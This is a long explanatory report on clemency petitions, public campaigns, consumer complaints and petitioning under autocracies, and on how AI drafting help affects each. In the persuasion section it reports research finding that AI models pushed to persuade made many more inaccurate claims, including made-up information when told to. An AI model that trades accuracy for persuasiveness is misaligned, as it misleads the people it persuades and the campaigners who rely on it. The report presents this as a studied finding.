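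A jury convicted Glenn Brooks over the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He refused President Trump's pardon so that he could pursue his appeal and prove his innocence, but the appeals court vacated his convictions and treated the case as over. The Supreme Court declined to hear him in March 2026 and gave no reasons (Vadum 2026, *Supreme Court Won't Let Jan. 6 Defendant Challenge His Pardon From Trump*), so it's unclear how far a defendant's right to refuse a pardon still goes.

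### Prisoners whom the state presses to ask

In Belarus, officials are often keener on a clemency petition than the prisoner is. When President Alexander Lukashenko pardoned 32 people in July 2026, the state newspaper's announcement, SB News' *Belarus' President pardoned 32 convicts on eve of Independence Day*, said all of them had asked for clemency, "admitting their guilt and repenting". Meduza's *Alexander Lukashenko pardons another 15 people* (2026) reports that the state news agency gave a similar account of 15 more people pardoned in September.

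In *They changed me into regular clothes, gave me travel money* (2024), published by the Belarusian human rights group Viasna, a released prisoner identified as Ivan described how he came to write his petition. He refused twice and was told that the rest of his term would then seem like hell. The next day, staff put pen and paper in front of him and threatened him until he wrote. He was released, but his conviction stood, he had to report to an inspectorate every week, and he could not leave the country for as long as his sentence would have lasted. The prison also kept his appeal papers. Rights groups cited in ABC News' *Belarusian authorities pressure pardoned political prisoners, rights groups say* accuse the authorities of forcing pardoned people to appear in propaganda videos.

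Such a petition can do harm even without a confession. Mikalai Statkevich ran against Lukashenko in 2010 and went to prison. According to Human Rights House, officials hinted that he need not plead guilty, and he believed they would accept even a "demand" for release if he addressed it to the president. He refused because he saw this as an attempt to make him recognise Lukashenko's presidency as legitimate. An officer then boasted that they could forge a petition and no expert would detect the forgery.

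Pavel Sapelka of Viasna argues in the group's *Innocent people are forced to appeal to the dictator for their release* that a confession made under such pressure should not stop a later government from clearing the person's name. He points out that the Soviet Union and its successor states cleared Stalin's victims whether or not they had confessed. That may comfort someone deciding whether to sign, but Belarus doesn't yet have a government that would clear them.

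Some prisoners have been freed despite refusing to ask for a pardon. In Belarus, Viasna's founder, the Nobel laureate Ales Bialiatski, turned down a demand to petition, according to Nasha Niva's *Ales Bialiatski said he was demanded to write a petition for pardon*. Amnesty International's *Belarus* (2025) lists him among 123 people freed in December 2025. In Russia, prison officials pressed dissidents to ask for mercy shortly before the prisoner exchange of August 2024. Ilya Yashin told them it was pointless because Putin had put him in prison, he recalls in Mediazona's *Yes, you've been brought to Lefortovo* (2024). Vladimir Kara-Murza instead wrote that Putin was a dictator, a usurper and a murderer, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Exchanged prisoner Yashin condemns his 'illegal expulsion' from Russia* (2024). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin confirms Putin pardoned 13 prisoners freed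 in wide ranging swap* (2024) reports that Putin pardoned both men.

But these prisoners were famous, and foreign governments were bargaining over such releases. In a later update to its report, Human Rights Watch (2025) says that Belarus pardoned 250 prisoners in March 2026 after the United States agreed to lift sanctions. An unknown prisoner who refuses to ask for a pardon may have nobody bargaining for him. Asking does not guarantee a pardon either. *Łukašenka turns down request to pardon Russian opposition activist*, published by Pozirk, reports that Lukashenko rejected a petition from Sofya Sapega, a Russian citizen, though he pardoned her some months later.

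A signed request can also restrict what someone says after release. Birtukan Mideksa, an Ethiopian opposition leader and former judge, received a life sentence for treason after the disputed election of 2005. She left prison in 2007 under a pardon that local elders had helped to negotiate. Officials told VOA that the prisoners had first signed an admission of guilt and a request for pardon. In November 2008 she spoke in Sweden about how the pardon was reached, and she refused when the authorities asked her to retract her remarks. The Ministry of Justice revoked the pardon and reimposed the life sentence, according to Amnesty International USA. JURIST's *Ethiopia opposition leader released from prison* (2010) reports that she was freed that year after asking for a pardon again.

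An assistant that helps with a pardon request should explain what each version concedes, including in its form of address, and offer a draft without a confession. It should also find out whose idea the petition is. Viasna reports that a pro-government activist phoned prisoners' relatives and urged them to persuade the prisoners to petition. A mother who asks for help writing her son's pardon request may not know that he has already refused to make one.

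### Remorse in someone else's words

A model can accurately describe a claimant's arthritis from her answers, but a letter of remorse is harder to write because it is supposed to be evidence of what its author feels.

In Christchurch, New Zealand, a woman being sentenced for arson gave the court letters of apology. The judge, Tom Gilbert, asked two AI tools for a letter expressing remorse to a judge and concluded that hers were AI-generated, with small changes. According to ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI*, he said he wasn't criticising her for using AI, but he couldn't tell from a computer-generated letter whether she was sorry. He took 5% off her sentence for remorse, though her lawyer had asked for 10%, and sent her to prison for 27 months. He might have given less than 10% anyway, so the case doesn't show how much using AI affected her sentence.

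People have always had help with these letters. Lawyers polish them, and many prisons have jailhouse lawyers, prisoners who have taught themselves enough law to write for others. The federal commutation form has a space for the name of a lawyer who is helping. It would be unfair to forbid a poor petitioner the help that a rich one buys. Gilbert's point still partly stands, because a lawyer normally talks to the client first, so something of the client gets into the letter. Gilbert produced much the same letter without telling the tools anything about her.

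A useful test is whether a stranger could sign the draft. This passage would suit almost anyone:

> I am deeply remorseful for the pain my actions have caused, and I have used my time in prison to grow.

If the driver did know about the drugs, he might give these answers to an assistant's questions:

> I made eleven trips for my cousin. After the second one I knew what was in the van, and I kept going because he paid me $800 a time. In my fourth year here my sister's boy overdosed. Until then I hadn't thought much about who was buying it.

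An assistant should correct the spelling, put the events in order and otherwise leave the petitioner's sentences alone. This is consistent with the federal instruction to answer "in your own words".

### Petitions written for one president

Many federal petitioners now write with Donald Trump in mind. The Associated Press article *Pardon applications are being carefully crafted with 1 man in mind* (2025) describes the petition of Chad Scott, a former drug enforcement agent in prison for corruption. Scott wrote that he and Trump had both survived a bullet wound to the ear and been convicted of falsifying records. He called himself a victim of political persecution and denied his crimes in capital letters. The Justice Department received more than 9,300 petitions in about five months, compared with about 15,000 during Joe Biden's four years in office.

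It's unclear which standards now apply. The US Department of Justice still tells applicants that it follows its manual, but Liz Oyer, the pardon attorney whom the administration fired in March 2025, told the Associated Press that the traditional process was no longer being followed. White House officials replied that staff vet requests and look for rehabilitated, nonviolent people with good references. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed 63 more pardons and commutations, after about 220 earlier pardons and the mass pardon for the Capitol riot (Miller, 2026, *Trump signs 63 pardons and commutations*).

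There is no good evidence that flattery works. Trump pardoned P.G. Sittenfeld, a Democrat who had sharply criticised him. Eddie and Joe Sotelo, brothers serving life for a drug conspiracy, got out after Trump's clemency adviser, Alice Marie Johnson, took up their case. A staff report by House Judiciary Democrats (2026) alleges that success now depends on paying for access to the president's circle. They are Trump's political opponents, but if they are even partly right, a petition's wording matters less than Scott hoped.

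Advocates choose facts to suit their reader, and an assistant can honestly do the same. The driver could open with his harsh sentence and his prison record, and mention something he truly has in common with the president. Scott's ear wound is one such fact. His claim of persecution needs evidence, especially because a jury convicted him in 2019, when Trump was president. An assistant also shouldn't add admiration that the petitioner has never expressed.

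Restraint is also practical. Under the department's manual, a petition that one president leaves undecided stays open for the next, so a text full of Trump's catchphrases could reach a successor who dislikes them.

### Reaching a chatbot from a cell

Scott wrote on a prison typewriter. Prisoners at South Central Correctional Facility in Tennessee have no internet access either, but many use chatbots, according to Filter's *AI Chatbots Bring Unexpected Business Boom to Jailhouse Lawyers* (2026). Relatives type in the details of a case and pass back the answers, and some prisoners use contraband phones. Eight men brought AI output to one jailhouse lawyer in a single week.

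A prisoner whom Filter calls Craig had used up his appeals, so his family used AI to help with a commutation request to the governor. They entered information from his prison record, and the program compared his time served with that in similar cases, an approach he had never considered. Jailhouse lawyers at the prison check such findings, and charge $100 to $300 to file a motion that needs no research. They report no rejections of AI-inspired motions so far, but it is still early, and court motions are different from clemency requests.

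A relative using an AI assistant to draft a petition often can't explain why the prisoner committed the offense. The assistant should therefore list a few questions for the relative to ask at the next visit or call, and leave blanks in the draft until the relative has the answers. A prisoner with a contraband phone can use the assistant directly, but if a guard finds the phone, the prisoner may lose the clean disciplinary record that his petition relies on.

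### Questions to ask before drafting

An assistant should ask these questions before it writes anything, besides making the usual checks of facts and law:

- Does the petitioner himself want to ask for clemency, or is someone pressing him to?
- Which government convicted him, and does he want a pardon or a shorter sentence? A president can't pardon a state conviction.
- Does he have a court challenge open, or still time to bring one? If so, he should speak to a lawyer before he writes about the offence.
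- Has he applied before, and when did he get the refusal?
- What happened, in his own words, and which parts of the official account does he dispute?
- Is he a citizen of the country that convicted him?
- Who will vouch for him, and have they agreed to give their names?
- If officials published the text tomorrow, would anything in it endanger him, a co-defendant or his family?

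## Whether AI drafting makes complaints and campaigns more successful

Nobody has measured whether an AI draft helps a pardon request, but there is good evidence on two other kinds of petition, and the results differ. On Change.org, the largest site for public campaigns, an AI writing tool made the texts longer and more polished but did not bring them more support. In the United States, people who used AI to write complaints about banks and lenders got refunds or corrections more often than people who wrote their own.

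### The Change.org experiment

Anyone can start a campaign on Change.org, and visitors can sign it and then leave a comment. In 2023 the company added a tool, based on an OpenAI model, that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft. After a trial period, the company released the tool to all users in the United States, Britain and Canada on 2 October, and to those in Australia in late December.

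In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) treated those eleven weeks as a natural experiment, because the company's timetable happened to create a group with the tool and a similar group without it. They collected 1.5 million petitions posted between 2022 and 2024. The main comparison used 279,131 of them, all in English and from the four countries.

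A simple comparison of petitions before and after the launch would mislead, because support on the site rises and falls for many reasons. Difference-in-differences, the method Corpus and colleagues used, subtracts the change in the country without the tool from the change in the countries with it. Suppose 40% of British petitions got a comment before the launch and 36% afterwards. The tool seems to have cost four points. But if the Australian share fell from 38% to 35% over the same weeks, Britain would probably have lost three of those points anyway. The estimated effect is then much smaller:

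(36 − 40) − (35 − 38) = −1 percentage point

The subtraction works only if the countries would have followed parallel trends without the tool, as they had during the 65 weeks before the trial. Relying on one control country is still a weakness. Australia held a national referendum in October 2023, which could have changed what Australians petitioned about. Corpus and colleagues got similar results when they added New Zealand and India to the comparison, so an event specific to Australia is less likely to explain the findings.

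| Measure | Baseline | Estimated effect of access to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | 53.6 words longer (49%) |
| Median reading level | US school grade 8 | 1.5 grades higher |
| Variety of vocabulary (different words as a share of each 50-word stretch) | 0.80 | 0.05 higher |
| Average similarity between two petitions (scale from −1 to 1) | 0.24 | 0.056 higher (23%) |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | About 35% | 2.5 points lower, which could be chance |

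The similarity score comes from a program that converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists. The titles also changed. Short verbs such as "stop" and "let" had been the most common, but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent after the launch.

Independent raters scored petitions written with access to the tool higher than older petitions, by 0.96 standard deviations for writing quality and 0.86 for persuasiveness. Both differences are large.

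The study found no increase in support for petitions. The 95% confidence interval for comments runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.3, so the study doesn't show that the tool did harm, but it makes a sizeable benefit across the site unlikely. The share of petitions with at least ten signatures was consistently lower in the weeks after the launch than in the week before the trial.

Corpus and colleagues chose low thresholds, one comment and ten signatures, because most campaigns never get going (only 39% reach ten signatures). They found much the same with other thresholds. They couldn't usefully count victories because petitioners declare these themselves, sometimes without a single signature, and only 1.38% of petitions ever had a declared victory. The study therefore doesn't show whether any council or ministry gave way more often.

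The study also measures the effect of having access to the tool, since outsiders can't see who used it. A classifier that Corpus and colleagues built suggests that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions posted while it was available. The averages would therefore show only somewhat more than half of any benefit to its users.

### Why better texts got no more support

The evidence is against the idea that the tool attracted weaker writers whose failures hid everyone else's gains. The number of people starting petitions stayed within the range that earlier trends predicted. Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who got the tool between their first and second petitions, the second petitions were 39% longer, but the share with a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%.

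That fall is weak evidence of harm. The odds of a comment fell by 25% in this group, by 34% among people who had the tool both times, and by 17% among people who never had it, though this last drop could be due to chance. The margins of error overlap too much to rank the three groups. People whose first campaign does well tend to do less well the second time, with or without AI. A more useful result is that the tool brought no visible improvement for the 2,697 people whose first petition had attracted no comment, although a writing aid ought to help them most.

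Sameness is another candidate. Suppose the daughter of the woman in Leeds wants to stop the council closing an advice centre, and she thinks of this title:

> Don't close the advice centre that helped my mum appeal

A tool working from a one-line description might offer this instead:

> Ensure Continued Access to Vital Community Support Services

The second title would fit many other campaigns. But sameness alone would mainly put off people who compare many petitions, and Corpus and colleagues think few people browse the site that way. Most probably arrive through a friend's message, a social network or a news story, and see only one petition.

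The loss of personal detail could do more damage. The daughter's friends know her mother, and her own title gives them a reason to care that the other title leaves out. Consistent with this, Corpus and colleagues found that titles became less specific once people had the tool. The loss of detail would also explain why independent raters preferred texts that did no better with actual supporters, because a stranger judging the prose wouldn't know that a detail was missing. This is a guess, since nobody has tested the same petition with and without its local details.

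Readers might also have recognised AI-written petitions and distrusted them. Change.org didn't tell them that AI might have written a petition, but they could have guessed from the style. In a test on 1,601 Americans, however, openly labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). Distrust therefore doesn't look like the main cause, though people may feel differently when a friend asks for their signature in words the friend didn't write.

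Weak promotion seems to me the best explanation, because early signatures depend heavily on who receives the link. Suppose the daughter sends her petition to 40 people and a quarter of them sign, which gives her ten signatures. If a better text persuades 30% instead, she gets twelve. But if the petition took her two minutes and she feels less attached to it, she may send it to only 30 people. She then gets nine signatures, fewer than she would have got by sending the weaker text to 40.

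This would also explain an odd result. Before the tool arrived, well-written petitions tended to attract more support. Afterwards the link weakened, and on some measures it reversed. Perhaps good writing had never been the main cause of the support, and the people who worked hard on the text also worked hard to share it. With the tool, people can produce good prose without being that committed.

But Corpus and colleagues had no data on how often people shared their petitions, so they offer lower commitment only as a hypothesis. They suggest that Change.org could require a longer description from the user or prompt her to edit the draft. Instead, by early 2026, some visitors to its home page saw only a text box that launched the AI tool and could no longer choose to start without it.

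The result applies to a 2023 tool that wrote from very little information. An assistant that first asked the daughter what the centre had done for her mother could include that detail, though she would still have to send people the link.

### Complaints about banks and lenders

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank or lender to the company, which must respond and decides whether to offer anything. These complaints are therefore only partly petitions to the state, but they are the best evidence on whether AI help changes a decision in an individual case.

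Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. They used a commercial AI detector and classed a complaint as likely AI-written only if it scored 99% or more. Among complaints sent after ChatGPT came out, companies gave some relief in 49.3% of the likely AI-written cases and 39.9% of the clearly human-written ones. Relief could be money or something else, such as changed loan terms.

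Part of that 9.4-point gap comes from what people were complaining about. When Shin and colleagues compared complaints about the same issue in the same period, the gap shrank to about five points. Even then, people who use AI may differ from people who don't. They might be more persistent, or they might have turned to AI because they write badly.

To deal with this, the researchers needed an instrumental variable, which is something that makes AI use more likely but has no other influence on the company's decision. They used two, both recorded for the complainant's postal area before ChatGPT existed: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use. If they also predicted relief once AI was available, but not before, AI is a plausible reason.

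On this method, AI use raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). Shin and colleagues also checked 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found no sign that either fact about an area predicted relief then. The estimate would still wrongly credit AI if companies began treating complaints from these areas differently after 2022 for some other reason, and nobody can fully rule that out. AI may also have led people to complain who otherwise never would have, and their cases may differ from the rest.

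Three experiments with 1,010 people in total avoid both problems. In the first two, Shin and colleagues took 20 real complaints and had ChatGPT edit each for clarity, coherence or professionalism while keeping its facts. Participants imagined handling complaints for a company. Each read five complaints, never two versions of the same one, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money.

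Edited complaints scored 0.31 points higher with ordinary participants and 0.32 higher with people who had worked in finance. The gain was 0.17 in the third experiment, which used new complaints and kept the two versions about equally long, so extra length may account for some of the earlier effect. By comparison, an earlier pilot found a gap of 0.53 between complaints that real companies had paid out on and those they hadn't. Wording therefore made a noticeable difference, but participants were rating imaginary payments and had no budget to protect.

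The experiments and the records support each other, and together they are fairly strong evidence that AI editing helped these complainants. The finding is a little uncomfortable, because customers who suffered the same error shouldn't get different answers based on how well they write. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike, and that the bureau build writing help into its own form.

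Wording also has far less influence on the result than the company the complaint is about. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, studied 176,942 complaints about bank accounts, of which 14.9% ended with money for the customer. (That rate is lower than Shin and colleagues' because it leaves out other products and other forms of relief.) The company's identity was the strongest predictor of its response, scoring 0.51 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The specific problem scored 0.12. Bank of America typically paid in 30% to 50% of cases, while Capital One generally paid in fewer than 15%, and in later years in fewer than 5%.

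### Who uses AI to complain

Liang and colleagues found slightly higher AI use in areas with fewer graduates. The same pattern appears within highly urban areas, where the AI share of the text was 21.4% in less educated districts and 17.8% in the rest. But the share was 18.2% in highly urban areas and only 10.9% elsewhere, so any advantage AI gives was reaching rural complainants more slowly.

The state figures range from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, but much of that spread may be noise from small samples. The figures for California and New York, which each had over 100,000 complaints, were 17.4% and 16.6%.

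Language seems to have driven some of the early use. Shin and colleagues found that AI-written complaints first became common in areas where many residents speak another language at home, and were spread more evenly by 2024. Their overall figure of 9.8% in March 2024 is well below the 18% or so that Liang and colleagues report. But Shin and colleagues count only complaints that are almost certainly AI-written, while Liang and colleagues estimate the share of all text that a model wrote or changed.

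Both studies use data on areas, so they can't show which individuals used AI. In a district with few graduates, those few may be the ones using ChatGPT. Shin and colleagues do have indirect evidence about individuals. Their model implies that people who used AI would, without it, have been slightly less likely to get relief than similar people who didn't use it, which suggests that AI was helping people who started at a disadvantage.

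### Why polish helps one reader and not a crowd

The difference in what the two main studies measure doesn't fully explain the gap between their results. If only half of the Change.org petitioners used the tool, a 1.3-point gain across the site would mean a gain of about 2.7 points for those who did. That is the top of the plausible range, but still well below the 6.9 points for complaints.

A more likely explanation is that a bank has to deal with a complaint and can grant what it asks, while a campaign's reader has no duty to open it and usually no power to grant the demand. A letter that clearly identifies the mistaken charge and the amount makes the case for a refund easier to see, and the bank can also pay a small sum simply to close the matter. A campaign's wording can only influence people who have already clicked, and they often click because of who sent the link.

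Companies also have more freedom than courts do. A bank may refund a fee it was entitled to charge, but a judge must dismiss a claim with no legal basis, however clearly it is written. Cohen-Sasson found that American judges dismissed AI-flagged complaints by people without lawyers more often than other complaints, the reverse of the pattern at the banks.

The woman in Leeds is somewhere in between. Like the bank's customer, she is writing to an office that must consider her case, and a clear letter makes her evidence harder to miss. But the official awards points for what she can't do and none for professionalism, so it would be a mistake to tell her that AI will raise her chances by seven percentage points. An assistant will help her far more by noticing the two missing points for dressing than by improving her sentences.

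Even the complainants' advantage may not last. Shin and colleagues measured it when AI wrote fewer than a tenth of complaints, and a polished letter stood out more than it would if nearly all letters were. Companies may also learn to discount AI prose, and Shin and colleagues point out that this would hurt the people who most need the help.

### Letters to legislators

A letter to an elected representative is another private text with one intended reader, but the writer usually wants a vote or a public position, which is much harder to get than a refund. The best-known experiment is from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe it in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators. Students wrote some of them, and GPT-3, an early language model trained on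 the students' letters, wrote the rest. The letters took left-wing or right-wing positions on six issues.

Legislators' reply rate was only about two percentage points lower for the AI letters than for letters written by people. The rates were almost the same on gun control and health, but the AI letters did worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by up to four points. Some of the AI letters contained giveaways, such as a writer called Rebecca Johnson who described herself as a single father.

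Kreps and Kriner found that legislators' offices could rarely tell AI letters from letters written by students, even though the model was primitive by today's standards. Their experiment doesn't show that AI helps constituents, because it didn't test whether a voter's own clumsy draft would have done better after AI editing. They also counted replies, and a legislator can reply politely without changing her mind.

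Newer research has looked at the people whose support a campaign wants. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports an effect on what people do, which goes beyond changing their opinions. This doesn't show that an AI-written letter will persuade a legislator, who has a party and a voting record to consider.

Kreps and Kriner tell legislative staff to be wary of letters that lack specifics about the district or state, so a real constituent who uses AI should give her address and name the clinic or school she means. These details matter more now that staff in Congress use AI to sort constituents' mail, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, because a general letter is easy to group with similar ones.

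### Persuasive text and accurate text

A campaigner who asks for the most persuasive draft possible may get a less accurate one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after. An AI model then fact-checked 466,769 claims from the conversations, and on a sample its scores were fairly close to those of professional fact-checkers.

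The model was most persuasive when instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence. This moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

But the extra facts were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the instruction that asked for information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The number of claims per conversation also rose from fewer than ten to more than 25, so a typical conversation went from about two inaccurate claims to nine or more. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly, from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

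Training for persuasion reduced accuracy less. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among a chatbot's possible replies. This made ordinary open models 2.3 points more persuasive and cut their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With every setting at its most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

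The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of claims mattered, and there was no sign that making them inaccurate added anything. A model pushed to produce more facts may run out of accurate ones. An honest campaigner can therefore probably remove the false claims without losing much persuasive force, especially if she replaces them with true ones.

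These figures come from conversations, which have room for many more claims than a short text, and from models that are now more than a year and a half old, so they are not error rates for petitions. GPT-4o also changed minds 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 52% more. A campaign page is closer to the written message, so the daughter in Leeds shouldn't expect her text to be as persuasive as a chatbot conversation.

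*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT, Grok, Claude and Gemini all scored higher for hedging and discussing trade-offs with an information prompt than with a plain one. This is mildly reassuring, though a hedged claim can still be false.

A false claim also does more harm to a campaign than to a chatbot in an experiment, because the participants had no opponent present to dispute it. If the daughter's petition misstates the cost of closing the advice centre, the council can publicly correct that number and ignore the rest, and the people who signed will have put their names to a mistake. The error could also spread, because supporters tend to copy a petition's wording into their own letters and posts.

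She would do better to look up a few figures in the council's budget papers, give them to the assistant with the page numbers, and tell it to add no others. If the draft still contains a statistic she doesn't recognise, she should delete it unless she can find the source herself. She can describe her mother's experience of the centre without statistics, and the council can't easily dispute that experience.

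## What governments punish and what records a conversation leaves

If the daughter in Leeds annoys the council with her petition, she can expect a sharp reply at worst. She could lose her job or her freedom for the same text in a restrictive jurisdiction, a country that enforces laws against criticising its leaders or government. Yet many of these governments run complaint hotlines and web forums, and officials answer a fair share of the messages. A petitioner there has to work out which requests the state wants and which it punishes. If she drafts with an assistant, she also has to think about who could later read the conversation.

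### Why autocracies invite complaints

A ruler who faces no real elections and controls the newspapers has trouble finding out how local officials behave, since most of his news comes from those officials. Complaints are an easy way around them. If a villager writes that the clinic has had no doctor since spring, the central government learns something the county head would prefer to hide, and it can send a doctor before the village starts to protest. Liu and colleagues draw on earlier research to argue that autocracies therefore have reasons to permit criticism that exposes misconduct.

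In China, the staff who run a county's web forum typically send regular summaries of complaints to the county's chief executive and party secretary, according to *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016). To find out what makes officials answer, Chen and colleagues posted one request in each of 2,103 counties. The invented writer and his wife had both lost their jobs, and he had a sick mother and a son at school. He asked for help getting Dibao, a cash benefit for households whose income falls below a local minimum.

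About a quarter of the counties, picked at random, received only this letter. The others received it with one of three passages added. In some counties the man added that people around him had the same problem and that, without help, "we'll try to figure out what we can do together". In others he wrote that he would have to report the matter to higher officials, and in the rest he presented himself as a long-standing, loyal member of the Communist Party.

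Officials answered 32% of the plain letters. Hinting at joint action raised that by 10 percentage points, and threatening to complain to higher levels of government raised it by 8. Mentioning loyalty to the party added 4 points, which could be chance. County officials seem to worry about unrest and about trouble with their superiors, and not to care much whether the writer is a loyal party member.

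The experiment measured replies, which don't show whether a petitioner would have received a benefit. It also could not have detected reprisals, because the petitioner did not exist. About 60% of the forums required a phone number and 10% an identity number, and the researchers entered random digits that police could not have used to find him. A real petitioner who copies the threat that worked would be giving the county his real number, which police could use to find him.

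### Criticism and organising

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, studied which posts Chinese censors remove. Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,283. On average, censors removed about 13% of posts.

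They wanted to know whether censors go after criticism of the state, or after anything that could bring people together outside the government's control, even if it praises the government. To separate the two, King and colleagues found 87 sudden surges in the number of posts and traced each to an event. They classed an event as having collective-action potential if it involved a protest or a crowd, people who had organised one before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests. For each surge they then calculated:

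censorship magnitude = % of posts removed during the surge − % removed at other times on the same topic

The average change in censorship was 27 points for events with collective-action potential, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. Rises in food and power prices brought no extra censorship. A run on salt did, although the rumour behind it, that iodised salt protects against radiation, had nothing to do with the state. On one local website, censors removed every post supporting an environmental campaigner whom the central government backed, probably because he had a record of organising people.

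Joining a protest is dangerous for the first few people and safer for those who follow. Suppose ten workers are all willing to sign a demand for wages, but each waits for a certain number of colleagues to sign first. The first worker needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. If everyone can see the list, each signature prompts the next until all ten have signed. Without the worker who needs one earlier signature, the list stops at a single name, though the other eight are as angry as before. Officials learn from criticism that people are unhappy, while a visible list lets the workers learn this about one another.

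There were exceptions; censors also targeted criticism of censorship itself, for instance. The data are from 2011, before Xi Jinping took power. The political scientists Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky later argued that much of the surviving criticism concerned proposals on which the government had asked for comments. If they are right, the government tolerates a narrower range of criticism than it appears to. A more serious gap for petitioners is that King and colleagues did not study arrests or threats, and a critical post can stay online even when the police visit the person who wrote it.

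These results may be compatible with the county experiment, where a hint of joint action got more replies. Fewer than 5% of the county forums showed a new message to the public straight away. On the rest, staff saw the hint first and could try to prevent joint action. The hint also raised the share of letters that got a publicly visible reply from 21% to about 31%. Perhaps officials wanted the man's neighbours to see that the county was dealing with the problem.

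### Public pressure over pollution

Where a government wants complaints, public ones can work much better than private ones. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-month experiment with 24,620 large Chinese plants that have automatic emissions monitors. When a plant exceeded its limits, volunteers complained either privately, to the regulator or the firm, or publicly on Weibo, a social network similar to X. The volunteers did not complain about plants in a control group.

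Public complaints cut violations by more than 60% compared with the control group, and private complaints in much the same words cut them by about 25%. The volunteers also tested visibility directly by adding ten likes and shares to some of the posts, which otherwise averaged fewer than one. Regulators were 40% more likely to reply to the boosted posts and nearly 65% more likely to inspect the plant. They don't seem to have neglected other plants. Sulphur dioxide in the air was 3.5% lower in cities where 95% of plants were open to complaints than in cities where 70% were, though that result is statistically weak.

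The regulators already had the hourly readings, so the idea that complaints inform the ruler doesn't explain this. They learned from the complaints only that people had noticed. In the published summary, Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints appear to shift regulators' attention from economic growth to avoiding unrest.

The response probably depends heavily on the subject of the complaint. The volunteers were accusing factories, and China's central government had declared a "war on pollution" and ran a hotline for pollution complaints. A post about a county head's bank account might get a very different response, and extra likes could make that response worse.

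### Reprisals and laws against insulting rulers

In November 2025 a fire in a Hong Kong housing estate killed more than 150 people. A student named Miles Kwan started an online petition with four demands, including an independent inquiry, and more than 10,000 people signed. Police arrested him on suspicion of sedition and later released him on bail. Within days, the city's leader announced an independent committee led by a judge, which went a long way towards meeting the demand for an inquiry.

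Governments tend to punish organisers more harshly than signers. In 2008 about 300 Chinese citizens signed Charter 08, a call for free elections and free speech, and thousands more signed later. Police questioned many of them. Liu Xiaobo, who had helped draft the text and collect signatures, received an eleven-year prison sentence.

A person with no followers can break a law against insulting a ruler. Section 112 of Thailand's criminal code carries three to fifteen years in prison for each insult to the king, the queen, the heir or a regent, and anyone can file the complaint that starts a case. In January 2024 an appeal court raised the sentence of Mongkol Thirakot, an online clothes seller, to 50 years for Facebook posts. Netiporn Sanesangkhom, who faced charges over a street poll about royal motorcades, died in custody that May after a hunger strike. Even asking for the law to be changed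 can be dangerous. In August 2024 the Constitutional Court dissolved Move Forward, the party that had won the most seats at the last election, because it had campaigned to amend section 112.

Under Turkey's penal code, insulting the president carries a sentence of one to four years in prison, increased by a sixth if the insult is public. Justice ministry figures for 2014 to 2020 show 160,169 investigations and 12,881 convictions. Most investigations ended without a conviction, but an investigation can itself lead to a police interview, legal fees and a search of the suspect's phone.

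Nobody knows what share of petitioners suffer for petitioning. The best-documented cases are the ones that reached a court or the foreign press, and a worker who loses his job after a complaint may never learn why. Some deaths also remain disputed. Qian Yunhui, a Chinese village leader who had led petitions over seized land, died under a truck in 2010. Officials called it an accident, but many people in China did not believe them.

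### One wage claim in three forms

Suppose a builder in a Chinese county has had no pay for four months. The contractor is putting up a school for the county government. With an assistant's help, he writes privately to the labour ministry, which will probably pass the letter down to the county:

> I worked on the new middle school from March to June 2026. The contractor has not paid my wages of 31,200 yuan. I enclose my contract and attendance cards. Please order the contractor to pay me.

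The Chinese state invites this kind of complaint. It has special rules to protect migrant workers' pay, and officials can learn from a complaint which contractor is breaking them. The main risk to the builder is that the contractor may hear of the complaint and tell other firms not to hire him.

He then considers posting the letter on Weibo, addressed to the head of the county, with a sentence at the end:

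> Who in the county government is protecting this contractor?

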